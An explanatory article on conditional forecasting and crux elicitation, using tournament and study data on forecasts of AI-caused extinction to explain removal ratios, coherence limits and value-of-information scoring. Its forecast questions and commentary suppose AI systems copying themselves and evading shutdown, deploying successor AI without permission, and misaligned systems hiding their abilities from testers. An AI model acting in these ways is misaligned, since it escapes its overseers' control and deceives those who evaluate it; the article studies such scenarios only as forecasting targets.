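# Conditional question trees and crux elicitation: finding the premise a forecast depends on

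## How a single premise can hold a forecast low

A forecast of an event that has never happened is based on premises, which are claims about how the world works that make the event look likely or unlikely. Crux elicitation is the practice of finding out which premises a particular person's forecast depends on. It is most useful when people's forecasts differ by a large factor and no outcome will settle the disagreement for decades. Much of the research on it concerns one such disagreement, over whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction.

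In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put that question to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI or another possible source of global catastrophe. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of accurate short-term forecasts. From June to October they made forecasts, explained their reasons and argued in teams, and the institute paid for accuracy and for reasons that persuaded others. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so on questions past 2030 the institute rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers.

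Rose Hadshar reports, in a post written with the institute, that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other's views in months of argument. They find this puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing evidence, and less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already thought.

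Track records do not yet show whose forecasts of long-run risk to trust. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy, measured on the 38 tournament questions that have resolved so far, and beliefs about long-run risk.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argues in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that disagreement is much harder to talk about without a reference set of probabilities. That seems right, but we also need to know why each person gave the number they did. Two people can both answer 0.1%, one because of a single strong conviction and the other because of many ordinary doubts, and they would need to hear quite different things before changing their minds.

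### Degrees of belief, conditions and defeaters

Nobody can use past cases to calculate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so the probabilities in this field are degrees of belief. A person who says 0.1% is about as confident in the event as in drawing the one marked ticket from a box of a thousand. By convention, U stands for the ultimate question, the distant outcome that people are forecasting, and P(U) for its probability.

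A conditional probability, P(U|C), is the probability of U on the supposition that some other event C happens. Formally it is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of C. Since C either happens or does not, a person's overall probability has to be an average of two conditional ones, weighted by how likely each case is:

P(U) = P(U|C) × P(C) + P(U|not-C) × P(not-C)

Suppose a commuter thinks rain is 30% likely, and expects a 50% chance of arriving late if it rains and 10% if it stays dry. By the law of total probability, the chance of arriving late is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 22%. A commuter who accepts those three numbers but still forecasts 5% has made a mistake.

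Here, a defeater is a premise that, if true, blocks a path to the outcome. Epistemologists use the word more broadly, for evidence that undermines a belief. Most defeaters block only one path, but a common-mode defeater blocks them all. The name comes from engineering, where a common-mode failure disables several supposedly separate components at once.

There is usually more than one path to an outcome, and a single premise can hold the forecast near zero only if it rules out all of them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill everyone into five pathways: unintended, or intended by states, other institutions, individuals, or the AI itself. Humanity survives only if it prevents all five. If each had a 0.2% chance, the total would be about 1%. Someone who then became certain that no AI system would ever want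 to kill people would rule out one pathway, leaving a total of about 0.8%.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Someone who is sure that AI will never become extremely powerful can reject every path that requires extremely powerful AI. Whether that also rules out a terrorist designing a pathogen with the help of a competent system depends on how capable a system must be to count as extremely powerful. Rejecting a premise can therefore rule out every path on one list but not every path on a longer one.

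### Two forecasters at 0.1%

Forecaster A is 99.5% sure that no AI system built before 2100 will be powerful enough to threaten humanity as a whole. Call this premise D. If D is true, A sees no path to extinction, so P(U|D) is zero. If D is false, A is far from relaxed. A would then expect an even chance that people lose control of such a system, and a 40% chance that losing control ends in extinction, which together make 20%. The law of total probability gives

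P(U) = 0 × 0.995 + 0.20 × 0.005 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Forecaster B has no conviction of this kind. B thinks extinction would take five separate things: people build a dangerously powerful AI, its goals conflict with human survival, people hand it control of critical systems, their attempts to stop it fail, and it reaches even the remotest survivors. To B each of these is 25% likely and independent of the rest, so

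P(U) = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.00098, or about 0.1%.

A and B give about the same forecast on a survey, 0.1%. Suppose both learn that a dangerously powerful AI is certain to exist before 2100. For A this means that D is false, and A's forecast rises 200-fold, to 20%. B still has four uncertain steps, so B's forecast rises only 4-fold, to 0.25 to the fourth power, or about 0.39%. If B grants a second step, the forecast rises to 1.6%, and a third raises it to 6.25%. B would have to grant four of the five steps to exceed the 20% that A reached with one.

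B's assumption that the steps are independent is questionable. If building a dangerously powerful AI made each of the other four steps 50% likely, the probability of the whole chain would be 1.6%, sixteen times B's answer. Multiplying many modest probabilities as if the steps were independent gives a very small number, which is too low when the steps tend to happen together.

A's position has a close relative in scientific risk assessment. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, they point out, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The law of total probability then gives just over one in a million, a thousand times the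 report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the argument fails. One might object that extra uncertainty could as easily push the risk down. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is already so close to zero, practically any alternative is higher. (The situation reverses for extremely high estimates, which doubt about the argument pulls down.)

Their estimate of how often arguments fail is a useful check on A. They cite work on a biomedical database which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper faced the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and they note that this is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. A's 0.5% doubt about D falls within that range, and it is hard to justify much less doubt about a contested claim covering the rest of the century. Most people would describe 95%, 99.5% and 99.9% confidence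 in D all as "almost sure", but A's forecast would be 1% at 95% confidence and 0.02% at 99.9%.

### The removal test

The comparison of A with B suggests a test, which is to ask what a person would forecast if one of their premises were false and divide that by their current forecast. The load-bearing premise is the one whose falsity would change the forecast most. For A it is D, with a ratio of 200. B has five premises of the form "this step will not happen", each held at 75% confidence. Each has a ratio of 4, so B has no single load-bearing premise. The test also applies to high forecasts, since a person at 90% may be relying on one claim and would forecast lower if it were false.

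Assuming that premise D is false can multiply the forecast P(U) by at most 1/P(not-D), because P(U) can't be smaller than P(U|not-D) × P(not-D). That maximum is 200 for someone who gives the premise a 0.5% chance of being false and 4 for someone who gives it a 25% chance. The forecast rises by the maximum factor when U is impossible if D is true. For a forecast to rise a hundredfold when one premise is assumed false, the person must have been at least 99% sure of that premise beforehand.

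Nuclear engineers have long used the same ratio, which they call risk achievement worth. It is the risk with a component failed divided by the baseline risk, and *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2012) describes it as one of the most widely used measures of a component's importance. A letter on the website of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, lists it beside the Fussell-Vesely measure, which is roughly the share of total risk that involves the component's failure, and cautions that different measures give different insights. For example, all of A's risk involves the failure of D, and all of B's involves each of the five steps, so every one of these premises scores 100% on the Fussell-Vesely measure, and only the removal ratio distinguishes the conviction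 from the doubts.

One can apply the test crudely to the tournament. Hadshar's post gives forecasts for extinction and for catastrophe, meaning that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median by 2100 was 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe. If they gave up the idea that some thousands of people would survive any such disaster, so that every catastrophe led to extinction, their extinction forecast would rise between five- and sixfold. The experts' forecast would rise from 3% to 12%, and the two groups would remain more than fivefold apart.

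After the tournament, the institute also asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour across the board, arrives by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the experts who answered, it rose from 2% to 6%. Doubt about early AGI therefore lowers the superforecasters' median by a factor of a little over four, but something else keeps it at 1% even when they assume AGI arrives by 2070.

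Neither result comes near 200. This suggests that the typical superforecaster is more like B than A, but the evidence is thin. The follow-up survey did not specify that extinction meant a population below 5,000. Group medians also need not obey the law of total probability, and they could easily hide a few people like A.

### Premises that are easy to mistake for the load-bearing one

People do not usually say which premise would change their forecast, and the first reason they give, even if sincere, may have little effect on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes an example from Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most. One participant told him that it was a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of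 cause and effect, and the participant came to think that the problem might be solvable. McCluskey counted this as his main success with such objections, but he thought the man probably had other, similar cruxes that he never got around to describing.

The premise that most holds a forecast down is usually not the one the person feels least sure of. A puts the chance that people would lose control of a dangerously powerful AI at 50%, but becoming certain of it would only double A's forecast, to 0.2%. The premise with the 200-fold ratio is one A hardly ever thinks about, because it seems settled. The ceiling guarantees this pattern, since a premise that someone half doubts can hold the forecast down by at most a factor of two. An interviewer who asks "what are you most uncertain about?" will therefore tend to miss a conviction like D.

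In AI, the premise that is easiest to argue about tends to be the pace of progress, because it comes with benchmarks and dates. On the tournament's resolved questions about three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and domain experts 24.6%. But a superforecaster could fully accept that the group had underestimated progress, grant AGI by 2070 as well, and still give a forecast near 1%, a third of the experts' original median.

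### What depends on the answer

Evidence about D is the most useful for changing A's mind. A demonstration that cut A's confidence in D from 99.5% to 90% would raise the forecast twentyfold, to 2%. An excellent argument that powerful AI would be uncontrollable and lethal could raise A's forecast to at most 0.5%, even if it convinced A that extinction was certain once D failed. A would be right to find the argument beside the point, though the person making it would probably think A was being stubborn. The same argument would have some effect on B, because it bears on several of the five steps.

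The two forecasters should also watch for different things. A needs a warning system for one premise, ideally one that goes off well before 2100. B has to follow five developments, none of which would be alarming by itself. Forecasters can also waste time on the wrong premise. McCluskey complained that the tournament spread its persuasion too thinly over 59 questions, and said he would rather have concentrated on core cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability.

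All the methods for finding the premise start with conditional forecasts, which put the removal test to a person as a question. Value-of-information scores then weight each possible change of mind by its probability. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned interviews with experts into conditional trees, simplified networks of events that would each shift the final probability. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work out together beforehand what evidence would shift each person's view.

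## What a conditional forecast asks for

To put the removal test to someone, an interviewer turns the premise into a question C, with a deadline and a yes-or-no answer, and asks for three numbers: P(C), the chance of a yes, along with P(U) and P(U|C). Rearranging the law of total probability gives the forecast after a no:

P(U|not-C) = (P(U) − P(U|C) × P(C)) / (1 − P(C))

Rosenberg and colleagues used this approach in a 2023 study with 11 skeptics, whose forecasts of AI catastrophe were very low, and 11 concerned participants, whose forecasts were high. Their U was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In one of their examples, an imaginary forecaster named Alice puts U at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would put U at 28% if that happened. The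 yes branch accounts for 0.35 × 0.28, or 9.8 of her 20 percentage points. The other 10.2 points must come from the 65% chance that it doesn't happen, so her forecast after a no must be 0.102 / 0.65, or 15.7%.

Computing the last number saves the participant a question, but it can magnify small errors in the other three. A concerned participant with the alias Pascal put U at 9%. Pascal gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI would write and deploy better AI-writing software without asking permission, and would raise the forecast for U to 10% if that happened. The formula then gives 6% if it doesn't happen. If Pascal had said 11% instead of 10%, the formula would have given 3%, and 12% would have given zero. Few people can tell a 10% chance of catastrophe from a 12% chance, so the computed figure means little when C is likely.

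Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, asks for all four numbers. In one example, an expert first puts U at 10%, then thinks about a related event O and works out that the answers imply 13%. For instance, a 20% chance of O, with U at 45% if O happens and 5% if it doesn't, would give that result. Thinking about O revealed something the expert's first answer had left out.

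### The coherence limit

The three numbers cannot take just any values. Turned round, the ceiling on the removal ratio becomes a limit on how likely a person can think an alarming event is:

P(C) ≤ P(U) / P(U|C)

Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%, at most 2% to one that would raise it to 5%, and at most 0.5% to one that would raise it to 20%. Forecaster A is therefore exactly at the limit.

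The limit applies to all future evidence combined as well as to single events. A skeptic at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to having good reason, by 2030, to forecast 1% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues give this as one reason why no question resolving by 2030 could be expected to move the skeptics much. The limit is looser for downward moves. A person at 0.1% can be 99% sure of drifting slightly lower, and a person at 25% could coherently give up to an 80% chance to an event that would bring them down to 6%.

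One skeptic arrived at this rule unprompted. The participant had started at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million, and on a video call raised the question of how likely events in the next seven years were to change that forecast. The answer was about 50%, and the change would almost certainly be upward. The participant then realized that the forecast might already be too low and raised it tenfold. The reasoning is sound. If there were an even chance of a tenfold rise and otherwise no change, the average later forecast would be 5.5 times the present one, and the present forecast ought to equal that average.

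Rosenberg and colleagues checked all 647 sets of three forecasts against the limit. They illustrate a violation with a woman who has a 1% chance of leaving work on time. She can't also have a 10% chance of getting out of her last meeting by 5:30 and a 50% chance of leaving on time if she does, because those two figures imply at least a 5% chance of leaving on time. When a participant's answers broke the limit, the researchers asked for a revision, and they discarded six sets that stayed incoherent or that the participant declined to change. They discarded seven more in which the computed forecast after a no was exactly 0% or 100%, which is logically possible but not believable for these questions. The 13 discarded sets make up 2% of the total, and four of them came from a single question, on whether the median superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030.

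The 98% pass rate is weaker evidence of careful thought than it looks, partly because the researchers counted only what remained after the revisions. A participant who answers "no change" to every question will also always pass, since P(U|C) then equals P(U), and many skeptics gave that answer to many questions. Molly would keep the incoherent sets, which seems the better policy for finding a hidden premise. If thinking about a question changes someone's mind about U, the question was informative, and the change shows up as an inconsistency. A skeptic whose answers add up to 0.5% when the headline forecast is 0.1% has probably left a path to U out of the headline forecast.

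### Effects and signs

A forecaster can read "What would you forecast if C happened?" as a causal question about what C would do to the risk with everything else held equal, or as an evidential question about what they would conclude about the world on learning that C had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt allowed both readings, and they judge from the written rationales that most participants answered the evidential question.

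In their example, new rules might reduce the risk from AI, but a government that has passed them by 2030 may have done so because AI systems had begun to frighten people. Some invented numbers show how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI looks dangerous by 2030, and legislators pass strict rules with 80% probability if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Without rules, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AI looks dangerous and 4% if it doesn't. The rules cut each risk by a quarter, to 30% and 3%.

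| | Risk with rules | Risk without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential: we learn whether legislators passed them | 16.5% | 6.1% |
| Causal: someone imposes or blocks them regardless | 8.4% | 11.2% |

Someone who believes all this should worry more on hearing that the rules have passed, because the news raises the probability that they live in the dangerous world to 50%. They should still vote for the rules. The evidential and causal answers are both valid, but only the evidential one belongs in the formula for P(U|not-C), because the law of total probability holds for conditional probabilities and not for the effects of interventions. The overall risk in this example is 9.4%. If the person used the causal answer of 8.4% as the risk if the rules pass, the formula would give a risk of 9.9% if they don't, and news that the rules had passed would wrongly seem reassuring.

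So the study's figures on regulation are hard to read as opinions about policy. Participants considered whether the US government would formally implement at least five of the twelve policy ideas that Luke Muehlhauser had published through Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. The concerned group's median forecast was 18% if it did and about 28% if it did not. They may have thought the policies would work, or that a country able to pass them would probably handle AI well in other respects.

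### Growth as good news and bad news

The participants divided most strikingly over economic growth. The question was whether, by 2070, the world's real output in some year would be more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year. (It usually grows by about 3% a year.) Ten of the 22 forecasters said such growth would mean a higher risk of AI catastrophe by 2100, eight said a lower risk, and four said it would make no difference. In the concerned group, five said higher and six said lower, while among the skeptics, five said higher, two said lower and four said it would make no difference.

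Vincent, in the concerned group, put the chance of the growth at 35%, and the chance of catastrophe at 60% if the growth happened and about 14% if it didn't. Vincent suspected that economically useful AI and world-ending AI have a lot in common, so a boom would show that the dangerous kind was close. Stella, also in the concerned group, put the chance of the growth at 52%, and the chance of catastrophe at just 1% if it happened and about 20% if it didn't. The fine print excluded output from AI that humans did not control, so Stella took a yes to mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems, and found it hard to see how they would lose control of later ones. Xander thought that if humanity had come through a year like that, it had probably built AI far beyond human ability and survived. That would lower Xander's forecast of catastrophe from 35% to perhaps 25%.

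Almost everyone treated growth as a sign of what AI had become, not as something that would itself kill or protect people, but they disagreed about what it indicated. The four skeptics who saw no connection between growth and extinction differed from the rest on this point. One of them, Flint, expected extinction to come only from severe misalignment (an AI with goals its makers did not intend) and could not see why growth would be relevant to that.

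The group medians hide nearly all of this. The concerned group's median was 25% initially and 26% if explosive growth occurs, even though Vincent's forecast would double and Stella's would fall by 90%. Their opposite responses depend on whether an AI that makes people very rich must be one that people can control, a premise that their unconditional forecasts of 30% and 10% did not reveal. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest paying less attention to the much-argued question of whether AI will cause explosive growth and more to what such growth would mean for risk. The even split is a good reason to agree with them.

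### The yes that each person pictures

A yes-or-no question covers many different events, and P(U|C) is an average over the ones a person thinks most likely. Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, pointed out that when the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster pictures a system that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic pictures a trivial incident that satisfies the wording.

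Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe would be 30% if C resolved yes in an alarming way and 0.1% if it resolved yes in a harmless way. The skeptic thinks a yes has a 2% chance of being alarming and so reports a P(U|C) of 0.7%. The worried person thinks the chance is 70% and reports 21%. Their forecasts differ thirtyfold because they expect different kinds of event, and they would agree on the risk once they learned the details of what happened.

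The study's question about autonomous replication shows the problem in real answers. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The skeptics who thought a yes fairly likely tended to think so because the criteria looked easy to satisfy. Two skeptics, Blake and Kim, were largely forecasting different events. Blake gave a yes 15%, suspecting that testers could pressure a model into the behaviour under artificial conditions, and said it would raise his main forecast only from 0.20% to 0.22%. Kim gave a yes 0.1% and said it would raise her main forecast from 0.02% to 5%, but added that this depended on how far the result was "real" and how far it only passed some researchers' toy threshold.

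Forecasters don't always imagine the kind of yes that their general outlook would suggest. Ume, in the concerned group, put catastrophe at 60% and would have lowered that to 3% after a yes. Ume doubted that anyone would dare to run such a test on a powerful system in an open enough setting, and thought that a clever misaligned system would have little reason to reveal itself. Most of Ume's 6% chance of a yes therefore came from well-behaved systems that demonstrated their abilities on request.

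More exact wording reduces this problem, but Rosenberg and colleagues doubt it can eliminate the problem. An interviewer can at least ask people to describe what they imagine happening if the answer is yes, or split the question into an alarming version and a trivial one and collect a forecast for each.

### Ten minutes and one hour

The researchers recommended spending about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. Three subjects appeared in both sets, which allows a rough test of whether people give stable answers. The figures are group medians.

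| Question | Group | P(C), ten minutes | P(C), one hour | P(U\|C), ten minutes | P(U\|C), one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Skeptics | 1% | 1% | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| | Concerned | 40% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Escalating warning shots | Skeptics | 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.32% | 1.3% |
| | Concerned | 9% | 5% | 37% | 17% |
| US regulation | Skeptics | 15% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| | Concerned | 65% | 36% | 20% | 18% |

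The skeptics' conditional forecast on replication was four times as high in the one-hour exercise as in the ten-minute one, but the question's wording had also changed. The ten-minute version named only ARC Evals and asked about effective plans for replication. The one-hour version also counted similar projects, ran to the last day of 2030, and required a demonstration in real conditions or a close simulation of them. A yes on a stricter test is more alarming, so some of the rise may be due to the wording rather than the extra time. There may also have been no rise, because an appendix to the same study describes the skeptics' median update on the one-hour question as going from 0.1% to 0.25%, which matches the ten-minute answer.

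The change on warning shots is harder to explain away. The question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, killing 100,000 or doing $10 billion of damage. Both versions used that text, but the long one added that the harm had to come from AI acting on its own or be impossible without major advances in AI, and that falls in share prices did not count. Those notes exclude milder cases, so they should have raised the forecasts given a yes. The skeptics' forecast did rise, but the concerned group's fell from 37% to 17%. That group's starting median was 25%, so a yes raised its forecast after ten minutes of thought but lowered it after an hour. Perhaps with more time they gave more weight to how strongly governments would react. Individual answers in the long version ranged from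 6% to 90%, and the median of a group of 11 is a single person's answer.

The regulation question changed from "at least four" of the twelve policies to "at least five", and from policies "being implemented" to formal implementation by the federal government. These changes should have made it harder to satisfy, although the deadline may have been a year later. The concerned group's estimate of P(C) fell from 65% to 36%, as expected, but the skeptics' estimate rose from 15% to 50%. Estimating P(C) is usually the easier half of the exercise, since it is an ordinary forecast about the next few years, yet even these estimates were unstable. An analyst should probably trust these medians to within a factor of three or four, and be cautious about relying on the direction of an update based on ten minutes' thought.

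### Conditional pairs and conditional markets

People get better at forecasting when they find out how they did, which is possible for conditional questions with earlier deadlines but not for those about 2100. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2023) introduced conditional pairs in February of that year. Each pair joins a parent question to a child question, and forecasters give the probability of the child twice, once supposing that the parent resolves yes and once supposing that it resolves no. In the launch example, the parent was whether Bing would have at least 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community gave the child a 56% probability if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. To be consistent with these answers, the community's overall forecast for Alphabet had to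 lie between 44% and 56%.

When the parent resolves, Metaculus scores only the branch that occurred. If Bing falls short and Alphabet's value declines anyway, Metaculus scores the "if no" forecast as an ordinary forecast and never scores the 56%. This is fair, since no real-world outcome can show what would have happened if Bing had succeeded. But it means forecasters get the least feedback on "if yes" forecasts with unlikely parents. Someone who forecast on a hundred separate pairs, each with a parent that had a 1% chance, could expect a score on about one of the "if yes" answers. The events that would most alarm a skeptic are all unlikely parents of this kind.

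Metaculus later added histograms of the forecasts on each branch. Histograms would be useful for a question like the one on growth, where the median of two opposed groups falls in the middle and looks like no opinion.

In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on the same two branches. A trader pays a price p for a contract that returns $1 if U happens, but if C doesn't happen, the exchange cancels the trade and refunds the price. The trader's expected profit is P(C) × (P(U|C) − p), which is zero when p equals P(U|C), so trading should push the price towards the traders' conditional probability. The incentive to trade is weak when C is unlikely. If C has a 1% chance and the price is 6 cents too low, a trader can expect to earn only 0.06 cents per contract, and will have money tied up in the meantime. The market doesn't work at all for human extinction, because nobody would be left to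 collect the payout.

Prices in such a market don't measure causal effects any more than the 2023 participants' forecasts did. Metaculus tells question writers that a good pair may link two events because one leads to the other or because a third factor drives both. Traders who believed the invented numbers about regulation would pay 16.5 cents for a catastrophe contract in the market that assumes strict rules and 6.1 cents in the one that assumes none. An official who compared the two prices would conclude that the rules nearly triple the risk, although every trader thinks they cut it by a quarter. The prices would measure the effect of the rules only if something unrelated to the state of AI decided whether the rules came into force. For example, if traders knew that a legislature would decide by lottery, the contracts would sell for 8.4 cents with strict rules and 11.2 cents with none.

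## Scoring a question by its value of information

Once someone has given P(U), P(C) and P(U|C) for a few dozen questions, an analyst needs a way to rank them. Ranking by the size of the change in forecast favours dramatic but very unlikely events, and ranking by P(C) favours likely events that may have nothing to do with U. Value of information (VOI) takes both into account. It is the amount by which a person expects the answer to C to reduce their uncertainty about U, so calculating it requires a measure of uncertainty.

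### Entropy

The usual measure is based on surprise. If a person gave an event probability p and it happens, their surprise is −log p. With base-10 logarithms, a 100% event has a surprise of 0, a 10% event a surprise of 1, and a 1% event a surprise of 2. Because of the logarithm, the surprises of independent events add. Two independent 10% events have a joint probability of 1%, so the surprise at seeing both is 1 + 1 = 2.

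Entropy, written H, is the surprise a person expects on average before finding out what happens:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not-U) × log P(not-U)

Alice, the imaginary forecaster who puts U at 20%, would have a surprise of 0.699 if the catastrophe happened and 0.097 if it didn't. Her entropy is 0.2 × 0.699 + 0.8 × 0.097, or 0.217. Entropy is greatest at 50%, where it is 0.301, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Someone at 0.1% has an entropy of 0.0034, because a catastrophe would bring a surprise of 3 but has only a one in a thousand chance of happening.

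### The score and how to compute it

VOI is the entropy now, minus the entropy the person expects to have left after learning the answer to C:

VOI = H(U) − [P(C) × H(U|C) + P(not-C) × H(U|not-C)]

Here H(U|C) is the entropy of the forecast the person would hold after a yes, and H(U|not-C) is the entropy after a no. The result is called the mutual information between C and U, and it is zero when the two events are independent.

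Alice gave C a 35% chance, and her forecast would be 28% after a yes and 15.7% after a no. Her entropy would be 0.2575 after a yes and 0.1887 after a no, so the average is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887, or 0.2128. Her entropy now is 0.2173, and the difference of 0.0045 matches the figure Rosenberg and colleagues give for this example. A yes would leave Alice more uncertain than she is today, since 28% is closer to an even chance than her current 20%, but her average entropy across the two answers has to fall.

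The technical appendices of the Forecasting Research Institute's two reports get there by a different formula. For each possible answer, Rosenberg and colleagues and McCaslin and colleagues compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes it is

P(U|C) × log[P(U|C) / P(U)] + P(not-U|C) × log[P(not-U|C) / P(not-U)]

and VOI is the average of the divergences for yes and no, weighted by P(C) and P(not-C). For Alice that is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, which is again 0.0045. The two formulas agree because, by the law of total probability, the conditional forecasts average out to P(U), and the terms containing log P(U) then add up to H(U).

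In the second formula, Alice's VOI is the improvement she expects in her score on U from learning the answer to C. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the log of the probability they gave to what happened, so a perfect score is zero and all others are negative. Alice expects to score −0.2173 on U now and −0.2128 if she learns the answer to C first.

McCaslin and colleagues make a small error in a footnote, where they treat the divergence for a single answer as equal to the drop in entropy that the answer causes. For Alice, the divergence after a yes is 0.0080, but her entropy rises by 0.0402. The two quantities are equal only after averaging over yes and no. The scores are averages, so the error does not affect them.

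The formulas do come apart when someone's answers are incoherent. Take the expert whose headline forecast was 10% but whose answers about the related event O implied 13%. Starting from 10%, the entropy formula gives a VOI of 0.012 and the divergence formula gives 0.041. If the expert corrects the headline forecast to 13%, both give 0.039. The post *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, on work done jointly with Rajashree Agrawal, uses the divergence version, which accepts inconsistent answers as they stand. In this example the divergence formula is also much closer to the corrected score. (The post's code uses base-10 logarithms, like the institute's reports, although a comment in the code describes the output as bits. Bits need base 2, which makes every score about 3.3 times larger.)

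### Percent of maximum

The most informative question about U is U itself. Its answer would leave no entropy, so the largest possible VOI is H(U). This maximum is about 0.24 for a forecaster at 25%, about 0.0034 (roughly 70 times lower) for one at 0.1%, and 0.0000064 for one at one in a million. A forecaster who is nearly sure that U won't happen can't expect to learn much about U from any question, because even the answer to U itself would almost certainly confirm what they already think.

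Raw scores would therefore make nearly every question look useless to the skeptics. To address this, the institute divided VOI by H(U) to get the percent of maximum (POM). Alice's POM is 0.0045 / 0.2173, or 2.08%, meaning that she expects the answer to remove about a fiftieth of her uncertainty. The concerned group's better questions had similar scores. McCaslin and colleagues developed POM after collecting their data, because they found raw VOI hard to interpret.

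Rosenberg and colleagues give two profiles that show the effect of the adjustment. A concerned participant at 25% has a crux with a 20% chance of a yes, and would move to about 6% after a yes and 30% after a no. A skeptic at 1% also has a crux with a 20% chance of a yes, and would move to 3.4% after a yes and 0.4% after a no. The concerned participant's raw VOI is about 0.013, more than five times the skeptic's 0.0023. As a share of the maximum, the order reverses: the concerned participant's VOI is about 5% and the skeptic's is nearly 10%. In each group, the median participant's best question scored about this well.

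Dividing the scores by H(U) cannot change the order of one person's questions, since every score is divided by the same number. The division matters when an analyst compares people or averages over a group.

Because U sets the maximum, a question that partly repeats U, such as "U happens, and so does something else", will score well without explaining anything. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* bans questions whose resolution criteria overlap with those of U. The post also describes a small trial of the score at a 2023 forecasting conference. Half the participants wrote crux questions for hard problems, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half forecast on those questions and on others written by a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. The model's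 questions scored higher on average, but the tournament was far too small to show whether this holds generally.

### The score for A and B

Forecaster A's 0.1% forecast for U depends on premise D, so the question is whether D holds. A is 99.5% confident that it does, in which case U is impossible and the entropy is zero. If D fails, which A gives a 0.5% chance, A's forecast rises to 20%, with an entropy of 0.217. A's expected entropy after learning the answer is therefore 0.005 × 0.217, or 0.0011, down from 0.0034. The VOI is the difference, 0.0023, which is 68% of the maximum.

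For forecaster B, who needs five independent steps at 25% each, learning that one step fails would also bring the entropy to zero. There is a 25% chance of learning that it succeeds, which would raise the forecast to 0.39% and the entropy to 0.0111. On average, 0.0028 of the original 0.0034 would remain, so asking about one step would remove about 17% of the entropy. No other question about a single step does better, and B needs all five answers to reach 100%.

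If U is rare and can't happen without C, VOI is approximately P(U) times the logarithm of the removal ratio, P(U|C)/P(U). A's ratio is 200 and its logarithm is 2.3, while B's ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 0.6. The ratios differ by a factor of 50, but the scores differ by only a factor of about 4, because the large update in A's case is also much less likely.

### Red flags and green flags

A question can have a negligible VOI even if one of its answers would greatly change the forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a red flag if it would greatly raise a person's forecast and a green flag if it would greatly lower it, regardless of how likely the event is.

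The question about escalating warning shots, in which AI causes two disasters of increasing size by 2030, was a red flag for the skeptics. Their median forecast was 0.1% and would rise thirteenfold to 1.3% if the disasters happened, but their median probability for the disasters was only about 0.2%. A person with exactly those answers would have a VOI of 0.00002, or 0.5% of the maximum. The median of the skeptics' own scores was lower still, at 0.0000005, or 0.01% of the maximum. The three median answers come from different people, and few skeptics seem to have combined a big update with even a 0.2% chance of the disasters. If the person with the median answers had given the disasters a 5% chance, the same rise to 1.3% would have scored 17% of the maximum.

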